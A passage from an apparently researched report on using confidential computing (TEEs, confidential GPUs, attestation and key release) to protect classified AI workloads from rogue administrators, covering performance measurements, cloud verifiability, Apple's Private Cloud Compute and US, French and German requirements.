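An air gap protects better against stolen keys than against DDRop. A report forged with stolen keys is useful only if the fake machine can receive the agency's data, so at an isolated site the attacker would also have to connect that machine to the internal network. DDRop needs no second machine because it works on a server that is already connected.

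### Proof of location or operator

Locked facilities protect only the servers inside them, and a standard attestation report does not show where a server is or who runs it. According to *Proof of Cloud*, a remote verifier cannot independently establish the server's location or detect that someone is relaying a report from another machine. The diversion attack found by Sardar's team exploits the same gap. According to SC Media, a working group of the IETF, which sets internet standards, is now including formal verification (a mathematical check of a protocol's design) in its work on attested connections.

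Several proposals would add the missing information:

- *Proof of Cloud* proposes Data Center Execution Assurance, which links a virtual machine's report to evidence about the physical server and the data centre that runs it.
- *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation endorse machines, so that users do not have to rely on the manufacturer's signature alone.
- *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) suggests that an independent body certify the location and check the hardware for tampering. It would also require sensors that detect physical access, and names Apple as a company that already follows this approach.
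- Chuang and colleagues suggest that users accept only particular processors that they know to be in secure places. Several cryptocurrency projects were already introducing location checks or lists of this kind in 2025.

Evidence of a server's location would have limited the damage from TEE.fail. A thief with an Intel key could forge the processor's report but would also need to forge the data centre's evidence, which relies on different keys. However, customers who adopted confidential computing to avoid trusting the cloud company would again have to trust it, this time to identify its servers honestly and guard them well.

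An agency with its own data centre can usually choose the simplest proposal, a list of its own processors, and take a processor off the list before sending it away for repair or disposal. With SGX, the list can identify whole servers, because Intel's registration process gives a server with several processors a single identity (*Supporting Intel(r) SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*, 2025). A formal proof of location is more useful to agencies that rent capacity from a cloud company, since the company may move their virtual machines between servers without telling them.

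None of these records alone would reveal an interposer fitted by someone who works on site, because the server would still be in the right building, with the right processor and owner. Detecting the change would require a tamper sensor or someone who opened the server and knew what to look for.

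## Performance measurements and evidence from deployments

An agency that accepts the remaining risks of confidential computing still needs to know its other drawbacks and how well it works outside the laboratory. The main other drawback is lost speed, with published measurements ranging from under 1% to more than 60%. Several of these measurements come from companies that sell the technology.

### Speed on Blackwell GPUs

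In August 2026 Asad, Grunseid and their colleague Daniyal Khan published tests of NVIDIA's Blackwell generation on a server with two Intel Xeon processors and eight B200 GPUs. They ran each workload on the same server and disks, once with TDX and the GPUs' confidential mode on and once with both off. Their main measure was throughput, the number of tokens the server produces per second across all users. Their employer, Confidential.ai, benefits if the measured performance loss is low, but they also reported unfavourable results.

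| Test | Tokens per second, protection off | Tokens per second, protection on | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 on four GPUs, tuned software | 2,458 | 2,420 | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs, tuned software, first session | 2,586 | 2,493 | 3.6% |
| The same, second session | 2,582 | 2,510 | 2.8% |
| The same with short answers | 1,701 | 1,456 | 14.4% |
| Qwen3-8B on one GPU, standard software | 11,137 | 6,805 | 38.9% |

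MiniMax-M2.7 has 229 billion weights but uses only about 6 billion of them for each token. In these tests it handled 32 requests at a time, each with 1,024 tokens of input and 2,048 tokens of output, or 256 tokens of output in the short-answer test.

The protection also delayed Qwen3-8B's responses. The first token arrived after 409 milliseconds instead of 259, and each later token took 8.28 milliseconds instead of 5.48. At those speeds, a 300-token summary would take about 2.9 seconds instead of 1.9. One analyst would barely notice the difference, but the agency would need many more GPUs to serve the same number of analysts.

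The GPUs' own calculations ran at almost full speed with the protection on. Most of the lost time went on communication. The processor directs a GPU by sending it commands, and each command took 15.7 microseconds with protection and 3.45 without. The model server vLLM sends about 185 commands for each step, in which it produces one token for every active request. The expected extra time per step is therefore

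185 × (15.7 − 3.45) microseconds ≈ 2.27 milliseconds.

Asad and Grunseid measured 2.28 milliseconds of extra time per step with a nine-billion-parameter model, which cut throughput by a third. The extra time stays the same however many requests share a step, so a busy server loses a smaller proportion of its throughput.

More time is lost while the processor waits for data from the GPU. After each step, the GPU sends the new tokens back to the processor. An unprotected server prepares the next step during this copy. In confidential mode, the copy passes through the encrypted staging buffer, and the processor stops until the tokens arrive. With Qwen3-8B, the GPU was busy 57% of the time in confidential mode, compared with 74% without it.

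Encrypting the traffic between GPUs also adds overhead when a model is spread over several of them. In basic tests, encrypted NVLink connections carried 11% to 18% less data per second, and a short message took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7. Asad and Grunseid report a 10% loss for two traffic patterns common in AI models, but their own figures work out to about 16% and 13%.

Software changes removed most of the loss from commands and waiting. One change records a sequence of commands so that the processor can replay it with a single command. Another moves the copying to a separate part of the program, leaving the main part free to prepare the next step. On one GPU, the changes cut the time per token from 8.68 milliseconds to 5.63, about the same as without protection. With the changes in place, protection reduced throughput by no more than 0.6% across a range of loads, and by up to 6.5%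 in tests with other text lengths. Those throughput tests used Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger model that gives the GPU more work per command, so comparing their results with the 39% for Qwen3-8B may exaggerate the benefit of the changes.

Software cannot remove the slowdown from encrypting NVLink traffic, but an operator can reduce it by sending less data over the link. Running MiniMax-M2.7 on four GPUs instead of eight roughly halved the slowdown and kept 94% of the throughput. An agency that had spread a model over more GPUs than it needed would gain far more from using fewer GPUs than it would lose to confidential computing.

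The figure of about 3% comes from long answers, whereas the analyst's request has a long input and a short answer. GPUs exchange the most data while reading the input, so protection slows this kind of work more. With answers of 256 tokens, the performance loss for MiniMax-M2.7 grew from 9.0% with inputs of 4,000 tokens to 14.5% with 32,000. For Qwen3.5-397B, which Asad and Grunseid divided among the GPUs in a way that needs less communication, the loss fell from 11.1% to 1.9% over the same range. Both tests left out some of the usual speed improvements, so they probably overstate the loss in normal use. Even so, an agency that mainly summarises long reports should plan for a loss of about 2% to 15% until it has tested its own model.

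Small differences between these figures mean little. Asad and Grunseid ran the same eight-GPU test in several parts of their study, and single runs gave losses of 1.1% and 4.8%. The 2.8% and 3.6% in the table are more reliable because each comes from five repeats.

Their study leaves out start-up time, which matters because firmware fixes force an agency to restart its models. Schambach and colleagues timed one part of start-up, the attestation of a TDX virtual machine and its GPU, at about 1.2 seconds. Their verifier ran on the same server, and they skipped one signature check because their processor was a pre-production version, so a real check over a network would take longer. Loading the model takes more time than attestation. Asad and Grunseid found that data moved from the processor to the GPU at 3.5 GB per second with protection, compared with 51.6 GB per second without it. At those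 rates, a 140 GB model would take 40 seconds to transfer instead of about 3, plus the time to read it from disk.

### Why other tests found larger losses

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) found a much larger loss of throughput than the tuned Blackwell tests. The researchers, who work for Mozilla Anonym, rented a single H100 from Google Cloud. With confidential computing on, throughput fell by 15.0% with Mistral-7B, from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second, and by 17.5% with Qwen3-30B-A3B, from 994 to 820. These percentages are shares of the unprotected throughput, as in the Blackwell figures. The paper reports 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the protected throughput.

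Their figures for delay are less useful because the test sent ten requests a second to a server that could finish only about 1.5, so most of the measured time was spent waiting in a queue. Mistral-7B took 280 seconds to produce its first token without protection and 341 seconds with it. They recommend reserving 15% to 25% extra capacity as a starting point, and note that the larger model reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests when the protection was on.

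Wang and colleagues did not measure how long each part of the work took, so the cause of the gap is uncertain. NVLink cannot be the cause, because they used only one GPU. Software is the most likely explanation. Asad and Grunseid found a loss of 39% on one GPU before tuning and less than 1% after, and Wang and colleagues' losses fall between those figures.

*How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) provides better evidence about software because it compares three model servers running the same model, Gemma 4 31B, on one B300 GPU. NVIDIA had adapted two of the servers for confidential mode, and on such servers the protection added as little as 1% to the time between tokens. With vLLM, which NVIDIA had not adapted, it added about 30% under heavy load and more than 100% with few users. Verma and Drean work for Tinfoil, which runs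 AI models in TEEs and bears the cost of the lost speed itself.

Researchers found that confidential mode slows commands more on Blackwell than on Hopper, so an agency that moves software to newer GPUs without adapting it could lose a larger share of the software's speed. In a related finding, *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that a scheduling method that speeds up an unprotected server stops helping on a protected Hopper GPU and slows the server down on a protected Blackwell GPU.

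Software does not explain every result. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports a performance loss of only 4.4% to 7.5% with an unadapted version of vLLM on an H100 in Microsoft's cloud. That older version may have done less of the overlapping work that confidential mode disrupts. The paper also suggests running small models without a GPU. Llama2 7B ran on an Intel processor under TDX at up to half the cost of a protected GPU when it handled few requests at once. This avoids the unencrypted GPU memory and NVIDIA's secret code, but it is too slow for large models. The researchers are academics who received funding and hardware from Intel.

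At the other extreme, Schambach and colleagues lost 35% to 63% on an H200, using a small model and very short texts that gave the GPU little work to offset the fixed delays. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) made one H100 swap several models in and out of its memory and found that throughput was 45% to 70% higher without protection. An agency that offers its analysts a choice of models should therefore keep each one loaded, or expect to lose about a third of its speed.

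NVIDIA's own tests agree fairly well with the tuned results. *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* advertises 98% of normal performance, but only two of its fourteen throughput results reach that level, and the average loss is just under 4%.

| Who ran the test | GPU and conditions | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid, Confidential.ai | B200, tuned, long answers | 1.5% to 3.6% |
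| NVIDIA, the manufacturer | B300, tuned | 1.0% to 7.5% |
| Chrapek and colleagues, academics with support from Intel | H100, small model | 4.4% to 7.5% |
| Wang and colleagues, Mozilla Anonym | H100, heavy load | 15.0% to 17.5% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues, University of Murcia and IBM | H100, swapping models | 31% to 41% |
| Schambach and colleagues, TU Dresden and two companies | H200, small model, short texts | 35% to 63% |

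### Extra hardware for the same load

Suppose an agency's analysts keep 40 unprotected GPUs fully busy. If protection reduces throughput by a fraction L, each protected GPU does only 1 − L as much work, and the agency needs

40 / (1 − L)

GPUs for the same load. GPUs often come in servers of eight, so the agency may have to round up further.

| Loss | GPUs needed | Servers of eight |
|---|---|---|
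| None | 40 | 5 |
| 3% | 40 / 0.97 = 41.2, so 42 | 6 |
| 15% | 40 / 0.85 = 47.1, so 48 | 6 |
| 39% | 40 / 0.61 = 65.6, so 66 | 9 |

Adding 15% to 40 would give 46 GPUs, which is too few because the added GPUs are also slower. Wang and colleagues' way of dividing gives the right number directly, since 40 × 1.177 is also 47.1. In this example, losses of 3% and 15% both require one extra server, and untuned software requires four extra. An agency would save more by paying engineers to adapt the software than by searching for the hardware with the lowest published loss.

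### What cloud customers can verify

Customers need to know what is running, as well as get adequate speed. Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, examined how much of a confidential virtual machine's start-up a customer could check on the three largest public clouds in early 2025. Eisoldt, Galanou and colleagues (2026) later published a peer-reviewed version, *A Cloudy View on Trust Relationships of CVMs*, for the ACSAC security conference. Both papers report the same study, so they count as one piece of evidence.

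| Service | What the customer could verify | What the cloud company controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure, SEV-SNP | That the processor is genuine | Secret firmware, and a secret software layer that requests and stores the attestation report |
| Amazon Web Services (AWS), SEV-SNP | The firmware, by rebuilding it from public source code | A tool that alters the customer's operating system image before launch |
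| Google Cloud, SEV-SNP | That the firmware matches a value Google publishes | Secret firmware; the measurement omits the operating system |
| Google Cloud, TDX | The same, and the operating system if the customer trusts Google's firmware to measure it | Secret firmware |

None of these services let the customer verify everything inside the virtual machine. On Azure, the software layer requested the hardware's report once, at start-up, and kept a copy, so the customer could not add a new random number to prove that the report was fresh. Azure also offered protected containers (packages of software that run together) with a policy listing what each may do, but the component that enforced the policy was secret too.

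AWS was more open about its firmware, but it signed reports with a key that AMD issues to a cloud company for many of its servers. Such a report identifies the company but not the individual chip, so a customer cannot restrict key release to a list of approved processors.

Eisoldt and colleagues conclude that such services are strictly speaking unnecessary, because the customer still has to trust the cloud company. That goes too far for the threat of a rogue employee, since protection against an employee can work even if the customer has to trust the company. Google could put harmful code in its firmware, but an administrator who merely runs its servers may have no way to change the firmware without changing its measurement.

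The study also describes only one point in time and covers only virtual machines without GPUs. Microsoft was already developing an open-source replacement for its secret layer. Several of the researchers work for a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom, which sells its own cloud services. Still, ANSSI found similar gaps as late as October 2025.

Cyberus Technology's *Confidential Computing in 2026*, which summarises interviews with more than 40 professionals, also lists attestation among the hardest parts of confidential computing to get right. The largest group of interviewees had tried the technology and rated its readiness as medium. Cyberus works in this market, so it has little reason to exaggerate the difficulties, although it may want to sell help with them.

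### AI services built to exclude their operators

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac, such as summarising an email. Before a device sends a request, it checks the server's attestation report and confirms that the server's software appears in a public log that Apple can add to but not delete from. The request then travels through another company's relay, which hides the user's IP address, to a server chosen at random. An administrator who had tampered with one server would therefore find it hard to steer a particular person's requests there. An agency could route requests in a similar way, since its own administrators may otherwise know which server handles the analyst's work.

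Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, tested the service from outside. They reverse-engineered Apple's software on a Mac and an iPhone and confirmed that both used the published protocol. They also confirmed that the service's answers did not depend on earlier requests. Apple publishes the programs that run on its servers and a research environment for running them. But it publishes only part of the source code, and nobody outside Apple can rebuild the programs to check that they match that code.

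They found several faults in the tokens that devices use to show that they may use the service:

- PCC accepted the same "one-time" token between two and five times.
- It accepted tokens from a different Mac, although Apple's documentation says that it checks whether a request's tokens belong together.
- It skipped a signature check that appears in Apple's public source code.

None of these faults let an administrator read a request, but the skipped check shows that a running service can behave differently from what its published code suggests. *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) adds that neither the log nor attestation can show that an approved release keeps a promise such as never learning from users' data.

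Dittmar and colleagues finished their tests in early March 2026, before Apple (2026) announced on June 8 that PCC would also run in Google's data centres, its first deployment outside Apple's own. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that this version uses Intel TDX, NVIDIA's confidential GPUs and Google's Titan security chip, and that outside researchers will be able to verify it. Apple still approves the software. Google Cloud says that the two companies built an open-source version of the software that runs on the host. Users must trust more companies under this arrangement, but it may also make forgery harder, because a key stolen from one manufacturer's chip might not be enough if the device requires evidence from all of them.

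Meta's AI system for WhatsApp, which was vulnerable to the diversion attack, is a similar service, and smaller companies sell others. Verma and Drean say that Tinfoil runs every model inside a TEE, and Edgeless Systems markets a service called Privatemode to governments and regulated industries. These are the companies' own descriptions, and the marketing is not evidence that any government has bought Privatemode.

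### Amazon's Nitro system

Amazon relies on a different defence in Nitro, the hardware and software that run its cloud servers. Amazon's staff cannot log in to the servers and instead manage them through a limited set of commands. Amazon says none of these commands gives access to a customer's data. In 2023 the security company NCC Group reviewed the design for Amazon and found no gaps that would undermine these claims.

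A customer who relies on Nitro trusts Amazon to keep to that design, and the supporting evidence is a review of the design at one point in time. Amazon also offers Nitro Enclaves, isolated environments that can produce attestation reports. But Amazon's own hypervisor enforces the isolation, which makes Amazon both the hardware supplier and the cloud operator. Eisoldt and colleagues left Nitro out of their comparison because its attestation reports depend on Amazon and so cannot protect a customer against the company.

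Removing the login is, however, a strong defence against a single rogue administrator. An employee who cannot log in to the host would struggle to gain the control of the hypervisor that attacks such as StackWarp need. The approaches can also be combined, as AWS does by offering SEV-SNP virtual machines on Nitro servers. An agency could remove interactive logins from the hosts in its own data centre too, although someone would still need a way to update them.

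### Protected AI in government and classified clouds

The analyst's agency needs a cloud approved for secret data and an AI model protected by confidential computing. Suppliers now offer both, but evidence that an agency has combined them is much harder to find.

Google Distributed Cloud places Google's hardware and software on a customer's premises and can run without any outside connection. Tom's Hardware's *Google and Pentagon in talks to run custom AI chips* reports that the platform received US Department of Defense authorisation for Secret data in May 2025 and also holds Top Secret accreditation. NVIDIA has announced that Google's Gemini models are in preview there on Blackwell GPUs, and that confidential computing can keep prompts encrypted while they are processed. Google Cloud says the preview of its latest Gemini Flash models is for customers whose systems are connected to Google,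 and adds to existing support for air-gapped customers. It is unclear from these statements whether an air-gapped customer can already use Gemini with confidential computing.

The platform also has at least one government deployment. Kobuke, an account manager in Google's public-sector business, describes how the US Air Force worked with Google and the contractor General Dynamics Information Technology to deploy a portable, air-gapped version that can handle data up to the Secret level. This shows that Google's isolated hardware works in the field, but not that it prevents its administrators from accessing data in use.

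| Public statement | What it establishes | What it does not establish by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation for Secret and Top Secret data | The platform may hold such data | That anyone runs a protected AI model on it |
| Preview of Gemini with confidential computing | Customers can try the feature | That an agency has turned it on |
| Air Force deployment | A military customer uses the air-gapped product | That the product runs AI models in a TEE |
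| Reported talks on running Gemini in classified settings | The Department of Defense was interested | That the talks led to a deployment, or that it would use confidential computing |

The reported talks also covered TPUs, Google's own AI chips. NVIDIA's confidential mode works only on NVIDIA's GPUs, so a TPU system would need separate protection with its own evidence.

In civilian government, the closest thing to a commitment to confidential computing is a German rule on health data. According to Eisoldt and colleagues, the certification body gematik requires TEEs for electronic patient records, and providers must be technically unable to access the encryption keys. The rule applies to ordinary servers, so it provides little evidence about the cost or reliability of language models running in TEEs.

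Confirming that classified AI uses confidential computing would require an agency to state that it runs a particular model with the technology turned on, and preferably to say who checks the attestation reports. None of the Google announcements includes such a statement. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle also run clouds for classified US work, and agencies rarely publish how they configure such systems. An agency may already be using the technology without saying so, but then others cannot learn from its results.

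## Government requirements and how they follow from the threat

No public US law or standard appears to require confidential computing for classified AI. US rules require agencies to limit their administrators' rights, split duties among them and monitor them, but mostly leave the choice of technology to each agency. Voluntary guidance led by the NSA recommends protecting data in use. Germany requires trusted execution environments (TEEs) for some health services. France does not accept TEEs as a substitute for a trustworthy cloud provider.

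### Access and hardware controls in NIST's catalogue

Most US government security rules draw on NIST Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of more than 1,000 controls and optional additions. An agency starts from a baseline, a ready-made selection of controls for systems of low, moderate or high impact, and then adjusts it. Several controls bear on the analyst's server:

| Control | What it asks for | Baselines | Effect on a host administrator |
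|---|---|---|---|
| Separation of duties (AC-5) | Different people hold duties that would be dangerous together | Moderate, high | Can keep host control and key custody apart |
| Least privilege (AC-6) | People get only the access their work needs | Moderate, high | Reduces the number of administrators |
| Dual authorisation (AC-3(2)) | Two people approve chosen commands | None | Could cover copying memory |
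| Shared resources (SC-4) | One user's leftover data does not reach another | Moderate, high | None; it protects tenants from each other |
| Protection at rest (SC-28) | Stored data stays secret and unaltered | Moderate, high | None for data in use |
| Hardware-enforced separation (SC-49) | Hardware separates areas that the agency defines | None | Could justify a TEE |

Least privilege cannot solve the problem alone, because host administrators need control of the hypervisor to do their jobs.

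The control on hardware-enforced separation comes closest to confidential computing. An agency could define the host and the analyst's virtual machine as separate areas, and a TEE would then be one way to meet the control. An authorising official can therefore demand confidential computing for a particular system without waiting for a new law. Another optional control, hardware-based protection (SC-51), concerns locking firmware against changes, so it could help against Fabricked and Mior, which both require control of the start-up firmware.

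NIST's baselines do not fully address hostile insiders or classified information, so an agency that adopts one unchanged has not planned for this threat. Bartock and colleagues address it in NIST's draft on key release, but they offer the draft as a blueprint rather than a rule.

### Rules for classified systems

A system is a national security system under US law if it handles classified information or supports intelligence, military command or weapons. The Committee on National Security Systems sets the rules for these systems. Its Instruction 1253 adds controls to NIST's catalogue, partly because the Committee assumes that insiders and advanced attackers are a danger. Each system is rated separately for confidentiality, integrity and availability, so the analyst's server could need the strictest controls for confidentiality and looser ones for availability. That suits confidential computing,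 which does not protect availability.

Agencies must also monitor the people who use classified networks. President Obama ordered insider threat programs in 2011, after Chelsea Manning's disclosures to WikiLeaks, and minimum standards followed in 2012. A 2014 directive from the committee lists what the monitoring tools must be able to do:

- record keystrokes
- record the content of applications such as email and chat
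- capture screens
- follow a file when someone renames or moves it
- link each action to a named user

These tools can record a host administrator's command to copy memory if they also cover the server and its administration interfaces. They produce evidence after the memory has been copied, whereas a TEE aims to make the copy unreadable.

The Defense Department sorts cloud services by impact level, according to the data they may hold:

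| Impact level | Data |
|---|---|
| 2 | Public and other low-sensitivity information |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret |
| 5 | More sensitive unclassified information, including some national security systems |
| 6 | Classified information up to Secret |

The Defense Department's higher cloud impact levels also require separate infrastructure and vetted staff, and a level 6 service must run in facilities approved for classified work. Top Secret systems follow separate rules. The impact level rules determine who may become a host administrator, but the case of the department's digital escorts shows that vetting alone is not enough. Confidential computing also limits what an administrator can read.

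### The NSA-led guidance of May 2025

The clearest US recommendation is in *AI Data Security* (2025), which the NSA wrote with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. *AI Data Security* advises organisations to "Provide secure enclaves for data processing" and to encrypt data in storage, in transit and during processing. When it released the guidance, the NSA (2025) encouraged owners of national security systems to adopt it but did not order them to.

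The guidance mainly covers data that someone has corrupted, such as poisoned training data. Its advice on enclaves does not mention attestation or key release, so an agency could follow its wording by turning on confidential virtual machines and never checking an attestation report. That would leave the agency exposed to an administrator who started an ordinary virtual machine instead.

The NSA and its partners recommend multi-party computation for running models, but warn that such techniques can require a lot of computation. At the speeds reported for LLaMA-7B, it would be too slow for an analyst waiting for a summary. The NSA and its partners also describe AES-256, an encryption method with 256-bit keys, as the industry standard. Some older server processors, including AMD's Milan, encrypt memory with 128-bit keys, so a buyer should check the key length.

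The guidance's most useful rule for the analyst's server is that an AI system's output should generally have the same classification as its input. Even a short summary of a Secret report would be Secret. An agency should apply the same rule to activations, the KV cache, logs and crash files, because attackers can recover text from all of them. Anyone who administers the disks that hold the cache would then need the same clearance as the analyst, unless the cache is encrypted with a key they cannot obtain. The guidance also advises organisations to securely erase drives that held AI data before reusing or discarding them.

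### Defence legislation

Congress sets much of US defence policy through the annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, contains two sections on AI security, neither of which mentions confidential computing.

Section 1512 gave the Defense Department 180 days, until June 16, 2026, to adopt a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity. The policy must cover threats such as data leakage and model tampering, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. The section also required a report to Congress by August 31, 2026, including an analysis of whether commercial tools that control AI systems as they run could reduce data exposure. Confidential computing would fit well in that analysis. The section does not require the department to publish the policy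 or the report, and it is unclear whether the department met either deadline.

Section 1513 covers contractors, including companies that host AI for the department. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the department must develop a security framework that covers insider threats, tampering, theft, counterfeit parts and continuous monitoring, and then write it into its contracting rules. The strictest tier must offer protection similar to that of national security systems. The rules for those systems don't appear to require confidential computing either, so this tier doesn't appear to make it mandatory.

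The section's definition of the technology to protect lists source code, model weights, development data and evaluation software, but not users' prompts or the model's answers. The department could still include them, because the list is not exhaustive and the framework must also address the exposure of data. It should do so explicitly, because a contractor could otherwise guard the weights well and leave the analyst's report readable.

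Congress also told the department to weigh the security benefits against any slowdown in AI development, which gives the department a reason to hesitate over a technique that takes expert work to deploy. Congress left the choice of technique for AI systems to the department, but it was more specific elsewhere in the same act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, another provision requires encryption and continuous monitoring for staff with sensitive national security functions.

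Lawmakers proposed further measures in 2026. A draft from May, published in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, contains several that bear on confidential computing:

- **Fast deployment.** The department would aim to make new AI systems available on its main AI platforms within 30 days of their public release, across classification levels and with "appropriate security controls and data isolation".
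- **Incident reports.** A new program would record AI incidents and vulnerabilities in the department. It might eventually supply the evidence on insiders and AI that public criminal cases lack.
- **Top Secret networks.** The department would plan their modernisation, including computing for AI. The plan would be classified, so the public might not learn whether it includes confidential computing.
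- **Tamper detection.** The committee also asked the Army to report on hardware that resists and detects tampering, which could help against interposers.

The 30-day target would be hard to meet with careful attestation. For each new model, the agency has to build, inspect and test a software image and record its expected measurements. The draft would let officials reuse earlier authorisation documents. Officials could keep general rules, such as a ban on debugging, but a new image needs new measurements.

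A separate bill from senators of both parties takes a lighter approach. It would create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a pilot of automated "data security posture management" for AI systems. On December 8, 2026, the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text of the act, which had not yet become law. Data security posture management tools find where an organisation keeps sensitive data and who can open it. They could reveal that an administrator has permission to read saved conversations, which is a more likely route for a thief than a memory dump, but they do not stop a host from reading memory.

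### France and Germany

France's SecNumCloud is a security qualification for cloud services that handle sensitive data. Its section 19.6 protects customers against laws from outside the European Union that could force a provider to hand over data. It requires the provider to have its headquarters in the EU and limits how much of it non-EU shareholders may own. Confidential computing cannot change who owns a company or which courts can give it orders, which helps explain why ANSSI says the technique does not meet section 19.6 on its own.

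A TEE could still limit what such a company could hand over by preventing it from reading the data. But a provider under a court order also has physical possession of the servers and may supply some of the software in the virtual machine. Foreign ownership matters less for an agency that uses its own data centre, although in most countries the chips still come from foreign manufacturers.

ANSSI also warns about what cloud companies call "confidential services", such as databases that supposedly run in protected environments. The provider controls these services and many customers share them, so a customer cannot meaningfully attest them. ANSSI advises treating them with the same caution as the ordinary versions.

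In Germany, gematik requires TEEs for electronic patient records. According to Eisoldt and colleagues, it also requires them for a confidential healthcare cloud and the services that confirm patients' identities. The operator must have no access to the encryption keys and must be technically unable to build profiles of users. This requirement is known as provider exclusion.

Germany's approach would be a better model for an AI rule than a requirement to buy a particular processor, because Germany specifies what the operator must be unable to do. But such a rule also needs a way to check compliance, because a service can use genuine trusted execution environments (TEEs) without fully excluding its provider, as the largest public clouds do.

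### Requirements for each attacker

Since US rules leave the choice open, an authorising official must derive the requirements from the threat. The table below does this for the analyst's server. It includes the analyst, the model's supplier and the key broker's operator, none of whom a TEE excludes by itself.

| Attacker | Needed controls | Proof to demand | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host administrator, or a thief with that person's credentials, using ordinary tools | Confidential virtual machine; GPU in confidential mode; key release after attestation | Current reports for processor and GPU; a test in which an altered machine fails to get a key | Shutdown of the service; unknown flaws |
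| Host administrator using a published attack | Patch deadlines; minimum firmware versions; separate control of hypervisor and firmware | Dates on which each fix arrived and old versions stopped receiving keys | Flaws without a fix; forged reports |
| Another tenant | Separate virtual machines; cleared GPU memory; dedicated servers for the most sensitive work | Server assignments; results of memory-clearing tests | Side channels on shared hardware |
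| Guest administrator | No interactive logins; two people approve each software image | The image's contents; both approvals | Conspiracy; harmful code that reviewers miss |
| Key broker's operator | Separate key custody; two people approve policy changes | Names of everyone with rights over host, broker and keys, with no overlap | Conspiracy; an outage at the broker |
| Technician | Locked racks; seals; two people at every repair; a list of approved chips | Entry records, seal numbers and inspection photographs | A hidden device that inspectors miss |
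| Manufacturer or someone in the supply chain | Controlled purchasing and delivery; inspection on arrival; other independent defences | Delivery records and inspection results | A flaw or stolen key inside a genuine chip |
| Model supplier | Images the agency can rebuild; agency approval of updates; no route for data out | Matching independent builds; the measurement of the approved weights | Harmful behaviour already in the model |
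| Analyst | Permission checks on every document the model fetches; user monitoring | Tests with accounts that lack permission; monitoring records | Notes or memory |

The test with an altered machine is especially important because a valid attestation report shows only that one machine passed, not that the system would reject a bad one. An inspector could change a harmless line in the software image and ask the broker for the key. If the broker releases the key, the policy is not checking the software. The sample policy in NIST's draft does not check it either. The inspector should repeat the test with outdated firmware, with debugging on and with a change to the model server. The model server needs its own test because some measurements do not extend beyond the operating system.

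#### Two-person control and key custody

Two-person control works best when the system enforces it. If the broker accepts a policy change only with signatures from two people's separate keys, a rushed manager cannot waive the rule. The official should also ask who can reset those keys, because an administrator who can issue a new key in a colleague's name can supply both signatures.

Agencies often keep important keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that uses the keys without revealing them. ANSSI wrote in October 2025 that no available module could check attestation reports as part of its access rules. Other software therefore has to decide whether to grant access and then instruct the module, and an intruder who controls that software may obtain a key without attacking the module. The people who run this software need the same scrutiny as those who guard the module.

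A certificate for the module covers how the device protects keys, not whether the release policy is sensible. Fortanix describes its key manager in *Confidential AI for Air-Gapped Defense AI* (Shaik, 2026) as certified under the US standard FIPS 140-2. The NSA-led guidance calls for the successor standard, FIPS 140-3, and NIST had scheduled the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates to move to a historical list in September 2026, so a buyer should ask for a current certificate.

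#### Patch deadlines

Under NIST's catalogue, agencies must install security fixes within a period they choose. For confidential computing, an agency needs two deadlines. The first is the date by which the broker must refuse keys to servers without a fix, counted from the day the fix becomes available. An agency that tracked only installations could leave a forgotten server running old firmware and still receiving keys.

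The second deadline should run from the day a flaw becomes public, even if no fix exists. Mior became public before all its fixes were available, so a rule requiring installation within 14 days of a fix would not have been enough. An agency needs someone to decide within a day or two whether to keep the affected servers running, and to record who accepted the risk. For the most sensitive work, the agency could move the model to a different type of processor or to a dedicated server with fewer administrators, but it would have to prepare that alternative in advance.

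#### Physical protection

Before a server enters service and the broker accepts it, the agency should record each processor's identity, inspect the memory slots and seal the case. After a repair, two people should repeat the inspection before the server can receive keys again. Making key release depend on their signed inspection would link the physical check to attestation, which cannot detect an interposer by itself.

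#### Distrust of the model's supplier

The government may also distrust the company that supplies the model. On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court ruled 2-1 to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that the dispute began when the company sought assurances that the government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's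 speech. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November. Confidential computing addresses only part of this distrust of the supplier, because attestation can show that nobody has replaced the model the agency approved but not how the supplier trained it to behave.

### Attestation inside an air-gapped network

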